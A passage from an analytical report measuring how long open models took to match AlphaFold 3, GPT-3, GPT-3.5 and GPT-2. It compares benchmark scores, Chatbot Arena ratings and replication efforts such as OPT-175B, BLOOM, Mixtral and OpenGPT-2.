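The three models at the bottom would have looked close to AlphaFold 3 if judged on ligands, but they predict only about a third to a half as many antibodies correctly. (The OpenFold3 entry seems to be the 2025 preview.) Protenix is roughly level with AlphaFold 3. The two-point gap between them means little with about 155 independent cases, although AlphaFold 3 also leads slightly at the stricter thresholds. OpenDDE is well ahead, but its developers assembled the test on which it scored 66.4%.

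AlphaFold 3 may be better than the table shows for users with spare computing power. The 47.7% comes from five seeds, and Abramson and colleagues found that its antibody predictions kept improving up to 1,000 seeds. They didn't see a similarly large gain for other kinds of molecule.

Progress among the open models has been uneven. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, added estimates of how tightly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not provide, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3 in structural accuracy. David Baker's group released RoseTTAFold3 in August 2025 and described it as narrowing the gap with AlphaFold 3. ByteDance published a second version of Protenix in April 2026, and a chart in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* puts it above the first version and AlphaFold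 3 on antibodies. That same month, the OpenFold Consortium still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 on all types of molecule as future work for OpenFold3.

### Did withholding the code delay the others?

The protest letter correctly forecast "months of effort". The first reproductions took about four months, and Boltz-1 took six and a half. It is harder to tell whether they would have come sooner with DeepMind's code. The natural comparison is AlphaFold 2, for which the table gives months from the 2020 conference and, in brackets, from the July 2021 paper. AlphaFold 3 has only one starting date because its announcement and paper came out on the same day.

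| Milestone | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's own weights | 7.5 (0), for anyone | 6, for approved academics |
| First downloadable model close to it | 7.5 (0), RoseTTAFold | 4, HelixFold3 and Chai-1 |
| First fully open model close to it | 19 (11), OpenFold | 6.5, Boltz-1 |
| Fully open model equal on everything it predicts | 19 (11), OpenFold | Unfinished after 23, OpenFold3 |

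A fully open model came sooner after the AlphaFold 3 paper than after the AlphaFold 2 paper, even though DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and withheld AlphaFold 3's. This doesn't mean that withholding code is harmless, because the teams of 2024 started with OpenFold's data and software and three years of experience with AlphaFold 2, and Boltz-1 did not fully match AlphaFold 3. Withholding the code also gave people a reason to build a replacement. After AlphaFold 2, many groups fine-tuned DeepMind's weights instead, but AlphaFold 3's terms forbid this.

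The Boltz-1 project took four months in all, including preparing the data and training the network, so having to write the program from pseudocode must have delayed that team by less than four months.

OpenFold3 provides stronger evidence that code was not the main obstacle. Its developers could read DeepMind's code for almost a year before they released their preview, which still did not match AlphaFold 3. In the Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, the chair of OpenFold's executive committee, said that some of the tricks and settings behind AlphaFold 3 appear in neither the code nor the paper's supplement. The cost of the dataset was another obstacle that DeepMind's code could not remove.

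Withholding the code delayed independent checks. For six months outsiders could not run AlphaFold 3 on a large test of their own choosing, so rivals had to compare their models with DeepMind's published scores or with each other. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Boltz-1* release note, for example, claims AlphaFold 3's level of accuracy but describes a comparison with Chai-1. Companies were worse off than academics because DeepMind never licensed the downloadable model for commercial use. They had to wait four months for Chai-1's website or six and a half for Boltz-1's weights.

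### A system with no published method

Isomorphic Labs disclosed less about its next system, IsoDDE, than about AlphaFold 3. It announced the drug-design engine on 10 February 2026, saying that it predicts structures more accurately than AlphaFold 3 and estimates how strongly drugs bind. The company published a 27-page report of results but no method, and it offers the public neither weights nor a server. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and added that outsiders know nothing of the details.

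OpenDDE is an explicit attempt to match IsoDDE. Aureka AI Research's *OpenDDE-Preview* (2026) gives the release date as 3 July 2026, just under five months after IsoDDE's announcement. The weights and code are free for commercial use. Because IsoDDE's design is secret, OpenDDE's developers aim only to match its accuracy. Their main change to AlphaFold 3's design was tripling the width of the table of pairs, so that part of the network needs about nine times as much computation. Training took about 414,000 GPU hours, roughly eight times as many as OpenFold's reproduction of AlphaFold 2. Some of the data came from OpenFold3's release.

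The developers say that OpenDDE reaches IsoDDE's level of accuracy on several tests, but their chart of antibody results still shows IsoDDE ahead. They make no claim about drug molecules, because their early analyses found that a model's accuracy on proteins did little to predict its accuracy on ligands. AlQuraishi had been most impressed by IsoDDE's accuracy on drug–protein pairs very different from anything in its training data. The five-month figure therefore applies to a near match on antibodies, and OpenDDE does not establish how long the lag is for drug binding.

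## How long did it take to match GPT-3?

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights, so anyone who wanted a copy had to train one. In case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier put the lag at 23 months, counting up to OPT-175B, a borderline replication that Meta shared only on request. That is about twice the 11 months between DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper and OpenFold.

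### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The model was ten times as large as any earlier dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

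Earlier developers usually had to fine-tune a model on thousands of examples before it did a task well. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from the request itself. Given ten English sentences with their French translations and then an eleventh sentence alone, it would translate the eleventh without any change to its weights. This is called few-shot prompting. A zero-shot request contains only the instruction, with no examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

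The GPT-3 paper gives much of the recipe, including the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for eight model sizes, but OpenAI did not release its training software. It later sold access to GPT-3 through an online service, and public excitement grew mostly after users posted demonstrations on Twitter.

Customers could use GPT-3 this way but could not examine it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) argues that this held back research into how such models work and faults such as bias and toxic language. An online service is also awkward to experiment on, because the owner can change the model at any time. Zhang and colleagues suspected that safety controls on OpenAI's service had altered some of the GPT-3 results they were comparing with their own. Price was another reason to want the weights. Cottier estimated that 150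 million words of English cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service, but only $240 in computing for somebody running their own model of that size.

### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to replicate GPT-3. It released progressively larger models that anyone could download. GPT-Neo was a family of models with a few billion parameters, GPT-J had 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B, announced in February 2022, had 20 billion. EleutherAI trained all three on the Pile, a public collection of text.

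GPT-NeoX-20B performed worse than GPT-3, as expected from its smaller size. The group stopped at 20 billion parameters mainly because it had no money for computing. It had used a Google scheme that lends chips to researchers for free, but this was not nearly enough to train a model like GPT-3. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company that wanted to test its hardware, then donated the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. Stella Biderman, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that the group was "quite compute-constrained" and could not test as much as it should have.

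Lack of skill seems to have been less of a problem. Two people did most of the work, and they ran their chips at about 38% of the theoretical top speed, compared with about 47% for Meta's much larger team. Biderman credited long conversations with researchers at the leading companies, the group's experience with its smaller models, and a bit of luck.

With hindsight, EleutherAI might have matched GPT-3 with slightly more computing. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 30% of GPT-3's total. In March 2022, a month after its release, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little text. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would predict text as well as GPT-3 after 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, 13% more than EleutherAI used. But the group would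 have needed far more text, and two models that predict text equally well can still score differently on benchmarks.

### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. It has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 992 A100 GPUs, using a collection of about 180 billion tokens of mostly English text that included news, books, parts of the Pile and Reddit comments. Cottier estimates that training took 33 days. That comes to nearly 800,000 GPU hours, about 16 times what OpenFold needed to reproduce AlphaFold 2.

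Hardware fails often at this scale. Over two months, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that the run restarted automatically another 70 times or more. Training was also unstable. Sometimes the model's error shot up and kept rising, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy, lower the learning rate and continue from there. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

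Meta published its training code and the team's logbook of these problems. Papers on large models usually omit such details, so the logbook gave later teams a realistic idea of the staff time involved. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, but the licence for the full model ruled out commercial use.

Most of the 23 months had passed before Meta began. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the trained model, and that the paper appeared four months later. Meta must therefore have started in about October 2021, 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Its researchers already had experience training dense models of up to 13 billion parameters. The lag was mainly the time it took for an organisation with enough money and skill to decide to copy GPT-3. A team that started in mid-2020 would probably have needed longer than 78 days, because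 chips were slower and less open software was available.

### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a collaboration started by the company Hugging Face and French researchers, built it. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and hundreds contributed. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). The training data covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, partly because most earlier large models had been trained mainly on English.

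The French state provided the computing power through a grant on its Jean Zay supercomputer, where the team used 384 A100 GPUs. Training went more smoothly than Meta's. One or two GPUs failed each week, spare machines took over automatically, and the model's error spiked only once. Earlier trial runs had been unstable, and the team fixed this by switching to a number format that can hold much larger values. BLOOM's licence is free of charge but forbids 13 kinds of use, so it is less permissive than an ordinary open-source licence.

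GLM-130B, a bilingual Chinese-English model from Tsinghua University, followed in August 2022. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, paid for the computing, which used 768 A100 GPUs. The developers described the weights as publicly available, but in October 2022 people still had to fill in an application form to get them.

### What Cottier found in nine case studies

Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, learned by predicting text and used at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two were clearly weaker, but he included them because they were interesting for other reasons.

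He found only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, EleutherAI's and Meta's, and only Meta's succeeded. Other companies had built comparable or better models sooner, beginning with DeepMind's Gopher seven months after GPT-3, but kept them closed.

Cottier is 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's publication. Every such model he found involved a company with machine learning researchers and more than $10 million. BLOOM fits this pattern despite its hundreds of volunteers, because Hugging Face did much of the development and the state paid for the computing.

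He ranks access to computing as the main obstacle and expertise in training very large models as the second. In his view, data and published ideas held nobody up for long. He ranks three things that helped, from most to least important:

1. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do.
2. Donated computing, such as CoreWeave's GPUs and the French grant.
3. Open software for training large models, especially Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many chips. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used it.

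Cottier describes his account of what happened and why as "medium to high-confidence" and his forecasts as low to medium, but puts no percentage on either ranking. He also warns that the database behind the study is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

The evidence that computing was the main obstacle is fairly strong. EleutherAI had capable people and still fell short, and no group without its own money got far until somebody donated chips. The ranking of computing above talent is less certain. Cottier's estimate that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries leaves out the difficulty of finding people who could do the work, most of whom worked at the richest companies. The ranking of publicity as the most helpful factor also suggests that some of the lag came from lack of interest. With only two explicit attempts, one of them begun 17 months late, nobody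 can say how fast a determined and well-funded group could have replicated GPT-3.

### Were OPT-175B and BLOOM as good as GPT-3?

In Meta's own tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3, with some weak spots. Zhang and colleagues ran 16 standard language tests and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores. In the zero-shot tests, the two models did about equally well on ten, and OPT-175B did worse on three. Both models had erratic results on the other three, probably because the tests were so small. One had only 56 questions, so chance alone could move a score by ten points. The few-shot results are harder to interpret, because the paper's text describes the two families of models as similar, but a chart caption says OPT lags behind GPT-3. Cottier calculated his 2% gap from these results.

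Some of that gap may come from differences in testing. On the MultiRC reading test, Meta's researchers could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they ran GPT-3 through the online service. They left that test out of their averages, along with one that seemed to favor OPT, but they suspected their few-shot method differed from OpenAI's more generally.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), an independent comparison by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), gave 30 models the same tests with the same prompts. One test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it rated each ending separately, which is how OpenAI had tested GPT-3. That is about the same as GPT-3's published zero-shot score of 78.9%.

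When HELM listed all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and added five worked examples, OPT-175B's score fell by 49 points to 30.2%, barely better than guessing. Whether OPT-175B replicates GPT-3 depends on a difference of 2%, far less than the effect of this change in format. Small gaps between scores from different papers therefore mean very little.

HELM also found that the best closed models beat the best open ones on all its core tests, although OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B had greatly narrowed the gap within a year. The top closed models were newer than GPT-3, however, so this doesn't show that open models had failed to match it. The leader, text-davinci-002, was a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. On a set of reasoning problems in plain English, it scored 65.1%. Among the models trained mainly on text, OPT-175B came next with 29.4%, ahead of the original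 GPT-3. So by late 2022 open models had roughly caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, but OpenAI's customers were already using a much better model.

The evidence for BLOOM is weaker. Le Scao and colleagues list OPT, but not GPT-3, among the models they compared it with. They also wrote their prompts in advance and did not tune them, whereas Brown and colleagues tried different numbers of examples on practice questions and kept the number that worked best. BLOOM would therefore probably have scored lower even if the two models were equally good.

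Whether BLOOM matched GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, depends on who ran the test. OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, a table of results from published papers, gives 44.8% for GLM-130B, 39.7% for GPT-3 and 39.1% for BLOOM, each from a different paper. On these numbers BLOOM is 0.6 points behind GPT-3 and would pass Cottier's 2% test. However, GLM-130B's developers reported a lead over GPT-3 of only about one point, which implies GPT-3 scored nearly 44%. BLOOM would then be almost five points behind and would fail. BLOOM was probably a little worse than GPT-3 in English, since its training was spread over 46 languages.

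GLM-130B has the best claim to have beaten GPT-3. Besides the small lead on MMLU, its developers reported leads of four points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and nine points on BIG-bench-lite, a collection of varied tasks. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably the better model, although its developers had presumably chosen to highlight their best results.

| Standard | First model to meet it | Months after GPT-3's paper |
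|---|---|---|
| Replication within about 2%, weights on request | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 |
| Similar size and probably slightly worse, weights for anyone | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 |
| Probably better, weights on request | GLM-130B, August 2022 | 26 |
| Clearly better, weights for anyone | None by 15 November 2022 | More than 29 |

The last row depends on Cottier's judgement, which he held with 90% confidence. It gives the lag for a reader who thinks OPT-175B and BLOOM fell short and doesn't count access by request as open. For an academic who could get Meta's approval, 23 months is a fair figure, because the remaining difference between OPT-175B and GPT-3 is too small for these tests to measure. A company had to wait 26 months for BLOOM, which was probably somewhat weaker in English.

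## How long did it take to match GPT-3.5?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Open models about as good as GPT-3 already existed, but GPT-3.5 was much better, and OpenAI published far less about it. Estimates of how long open models took to match GPT-3.5 range from about 7 to almost 20 months.

### How GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3

OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to its note for researchers, copied in *GPT-3.5*. It hasn't disclosed how much training this took, but the results suggest a much stronger base model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% and GPT-3.5 scored 70%. Instruction tuning probably explains only a small part of that rise. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) briefly tuned Meta's model to follow instructions,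 and its MMLU score rose by 5.5 points.

Tuning made more difference to conversation. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI taught GPT-3 to do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

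1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to earn higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the step 1 model made it harder to learn odd answers that merely fool the reward model.

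The reward model scores single answers the way Chatbot Arena rates whole models. The gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. This improvement hardly shows up on academic benchmarks, and InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on a few of them. Ouyang and colleagues explain that such benchmarks focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. An open model could therefore match GPT-3.5 on these benchmarks and still be a worse chatbot.

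### A target that moved

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT follows the InstructGPT procedure. But outsiders don't know its pre-training data, tuning data or exact architecture (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*). The matches below are therefore open equivalents, not replications.

GPT-3.5 also refers to several models. One of them, text-davinci-002, led the 2022 HELM comparison and was on sale before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3.5 Turbo began running the free version of ChatGPT in March 2023, according to *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (2024). OpenAI released new versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in June and November that year. In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, so nobody can retest them.

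The choice of GPT-3.5 version matters most for mathematics and programming. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, and HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks. The table compares three sets of GPT-3.5 scores, in per cent. The first is OpenAI's own, reprinted in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The second comes from tests run at Carnegie Mellon University and reported in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The third comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

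| Source of the scores | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "GPT-3.5", early 2023 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| Akter and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, December 2023 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Meta, GPT-3.5 Turbo, July 2024 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 68.0 |

The MMLU score barely changed, while the other two rose by 20 points or more. Some of the rise on GSM8K may come from prompts that showed the model how to write out its reasoning. Better versions of GPT-3.5 probably explain much of the rest. OpenAI's early figures were much easier for an open model to match than GPT-3.5 Turbo was to beat in a side-by-side test.

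### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, even though Meta trained it only on publicly available data. Meta offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use. In early March somebody posted them online, where anyone could download them without Meta's permission.

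The largest LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU, 50.9% on GSM8K and 23.7% on HumanEval in Meta's tests, all below OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5. The instruction-tuned version reached 68.9% on MMLU, 1.1 points below OpenAI's 70.0%. Touvron and colleagues didn't call this a match because they compared it with a published score of 77.4% for code-davinci-002, another model in the GPT-3.5 series. LLaMA mattered mainly as a base model that others could tune, and chatbots built on it, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, followed within weeks.

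In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with its own tuned chat version, and this time it allowed commercial use. Llama 2 70B, the largest model, nearly equalled OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.9% against 70.0%) and GSM8K (56.8% against 57.1%), but was far behind on HumanEval (29.9% against 48.1%).

Meta also paid people to compare Llama 2's chat version with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. On this evidence, an open model matched ChatGPT in seven and a half months. However, Meta was testing its own model, the prompts included no programming or reasoning, and Touvron and colleagues report that raters agreed less often when two models were close. Votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the questions, were less favorable. In December 2023, Llama 2 was rated 28 points below the same GPT-3.5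 version, which means it would lose about 54% of their contests.

Other groups soon reduced Llama 2's weakness at programming. One trained it further on 90 billion tokens, mostly code, and then tuned it to produce Lemur-70B-chat. Chen and colleagues list Lemur-70B-chat ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at correcting code after feedback and on two of three tests of acting in a simulated or online environment. It trailed on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites.

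### Mixtral and the Arena votes

The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In each layer, a small router picks two of eight groups of parameters to process each token. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it takes less compute to run than a dense model of the same size.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reported that Mixtral equalled or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, 12 months after ChatGPT's launch. Akter and colleagues tested both models that same month with identical prompts and got a different result. In the table, MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems, BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a stronger model marks out of ten. The other scores are percentages.

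| Benchmark | Mistral's comparison: Mixtral | GPT-3.5 | Carnegie Mellon's comparison: Mixtral | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| MBPP | 60.7 | 52.2 | – | – |
| HumanEval | – | – | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | – | – | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| WebArena | – | – | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| MT-Bench | 8.30 | 8.32 | – | – |

Mistral's comparison of Mixtral with GPT-3.5 leaves out HumanEval. Elsewhere in their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that Mixtral scored 40.2% on it, below even OpenAI's early figure of 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The comparison includes three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, but Llama 2 had already matched GPT-3.5 on those, so they could hardly show whether Mixtral had closed the remaining gap.

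The Carnegie Mellon results depend on the prompts too. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning on MMLU, Mixtral's score fell from 68.8% to 59.6%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose slightly. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might give somewhat higher scores. But a better prompt is unlikely to close the 29-point gap on HumanEval.

Chatbot Arena's blind votes are a better test of Mixtral as a chatbot. Many of the models are fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, so voters judge the same thing from month to month. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. On 22 December 2023 the ratings were:

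| Model | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1121 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 1117 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 1110 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 1110 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | 1105 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1077 |

Mixtral's four-point lead over the June version gives it a 50.6% chance of winning a vote between them, so the two were level. Tulu 2 and Yi-34B, both released in November, had already caught up with the March version. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) named them as the leading open models on 7 December. Open models therefore matched both versions in the Arena about 12 months after ChatGPT's launch. Counting from each version's own release, the lag was about eight months for the March version and six for the June one. The Arena opened only in May 2023, so it has no votes on the model that ChatGPT launched with.

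The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made Tulu 2 by tuning Llama 2 70B differently from Meta. It rated 33 points above Meta's chat version, so tuning alone turned a small deficit against the March version of GPT-3.5 into a tie.

Tests marked by another AI model are less convincing. On one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, Yi-34B scored 29.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14.1%. GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger successor to GPT-3.5, scored only 23.6%, so Yi-34B's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak evidence.

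### The models of 2024 and SemiAnalysis's retest

By mid-2024 open models had clearly overtaken GPT-3.5. Meta released Llama 3 in April and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in July. In Meta's tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 12 of 13 benchmarks and narrowly lost the other, a test of using software tools. Even the 8-billion-parameter version beat it on eight. *Code Generation and Algorithmic Problem Solving Using Llama 3.1 405B* (2024) reports an outside test of programming knowledge in which the largest model scored 94% on algorithms, against 80% for GPT-3.5.

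Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) revisited this period for the consultancy SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They combined scores on GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100, scaled the other models' results to match, and averaged the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. By their account, open models closed the gap only with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86 and came out 19.7 months after ChatGPT's launch.

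The retest's strengths are that SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, followed the same rules where it borrowed scores, and chose benchmarks suited to the models' abilities. Unsuitable benchmarks can produce misleading rankings. *How far behind is open-source AI?* scores old models on current benchmarks, and the 2023 models all score so low that it had to exclude Solar Mini, which came out ahead of Mixtral and Llama 2 70B without really being better.

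Half of SemiAnalysis's composite comes from GSM8K and HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had its clearest advantages over Llama 2 and Mixtral. The composite doesn't measure how pleasant or useful a model is in conversation. These two features explain much of why its results differ from Mistral's benchmarks and the Arena votes.

The 19.7-month lag also starts from one model's release date but uses a later model's ability. Cloutier and colleagues tested fixed versions of closed models through their developers' services, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was not released until March 2023. Counting from then would shorten the lag to just under 17 months.

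Llama 3.1 405B was probably not the first open model to pass 75.7, either. It beat that score by more than ten points, after Meta had trained it with almost 50 times as much compute as Llama 2. SemiAnalysis picked one leading open model at a time, and its account of the period doesn't mention Yi-34B, Llama 3 70B or Mixtral 8x22B, a larger Mixtral that came out in April 2024. Meta's tests cover three of SemiAnalysis's four benchmarks:

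| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6 | 68.0 | 49.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88.2 | 75.6 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 80.5 | 66.4 |

If SemiAnalysis's tests gave similar results, Mixtral 8x22B would have had to trail GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 20 points on TriviaQA to get a lower composite score. That is unlikely, because the smaller Mixtral had already scored 71.5% on TriviaQA, so GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed more than 90%. The gap on these benchmarks had therefore probably closed by April 2024, about 16.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) similarly found that both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K within 16 months of December 2022.

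Fully open models took longer to match GPT-3.5. OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025 with its weights, code and data, beat GPT-3.5 in its developers' tests, according to Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*. An earlier fully open model may have done so too, so 27 months is an upper limit.

| Standard | First open model to meet it | Months after ChatGPT |
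|---|---|---|
| Meta's paid raters, no programming or reasoning | Llama 2 70B Chat, July 2023 | 7.5 |
| Arena votes, March 2023 version | Tulu 2 and Yi-34B-Chat, November 2023 | 12 |
| Arena votes, June 2023 version | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 12 |
| Mistral's benchmarks | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 12 |
| Most of Meta's 2024 benchmarks | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 16.5 |
| SemiAnalysis's composite, among the models it tested | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 19.7 |
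| Fully open model, its developers' tests | OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | 27 at most |

For everyday conversation, the best-supported figure is 12 months, because it comes from blind votes that neither developer ran. It probably took about 16.5 months for a single open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo at conversation, programming and mathematics.

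## What lags do other cases show, from GPT-2 to o1?

GPT-2, AlphaGo Zero and DALL-E 2 each had an open counterpart within seven months, though only the GPT-2 counterpart had reported scores close to the original's. Open developers took 16 months to catch up with GPT-4. They took 4.3 or 8.5 months to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, depending on how one measures the lag.

### GPT-2

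OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, publishing a paper and the smallest of four models, with 124 million parameters. It held back the others, the largest of which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed, with a 355-million-parameter model in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest in November. OpenAI watched for misuse over those nine months and found very little.

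Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original. They published the weights of their copy, OpenGPT-2, after OpenAI released a smaller version in August, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) had quoted Cohen about it by 29 August. The lag was therefore just over six months from GPT-2's announcement.

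The students had never worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit but gave few details of how it cleaned them, so recreating the data took more guesswork. The students collected pages whose links had more than three upvotes, then removed near-duplicates, text in other languages and anything under 128 tokens. Google donated the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000.

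The students compared OpenGPT-2 with GPT-2 by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The two models had similar perplexities on most of the texts the students tried. This is reasonable evidence of a match, but the students ran the tests themselves, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions about how OpenAI had run its own.

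A less successful attempt shows that the right size and enough hardware don't guarantee a match. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that spring. Leahy's post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of personal spending and the loan of Google chips more powerful than the ones OpenAI had used. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July. OpenAI then helped to test the model, and *Addendum*, Leahy's follow-up, gives the results (lower is better):

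| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.7 | 43.8 |
| LAMBADA | 8.6 | 109.5 |
| PTB | 36.5 | 202.3 |

Leahy blamed differences in the training set-up, some of which OpenAI's paper had left unspecified, and decided not to publish the model.

In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five other groups that had privately replicated GPT-2 since February, none of which had released a full-size model. The six-month lag is therefore the time until somebody was both able to copy GPT-2 and willing to publish the result. The students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model. In February 2023 people downloaded it about 1.2 million times from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models and data, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

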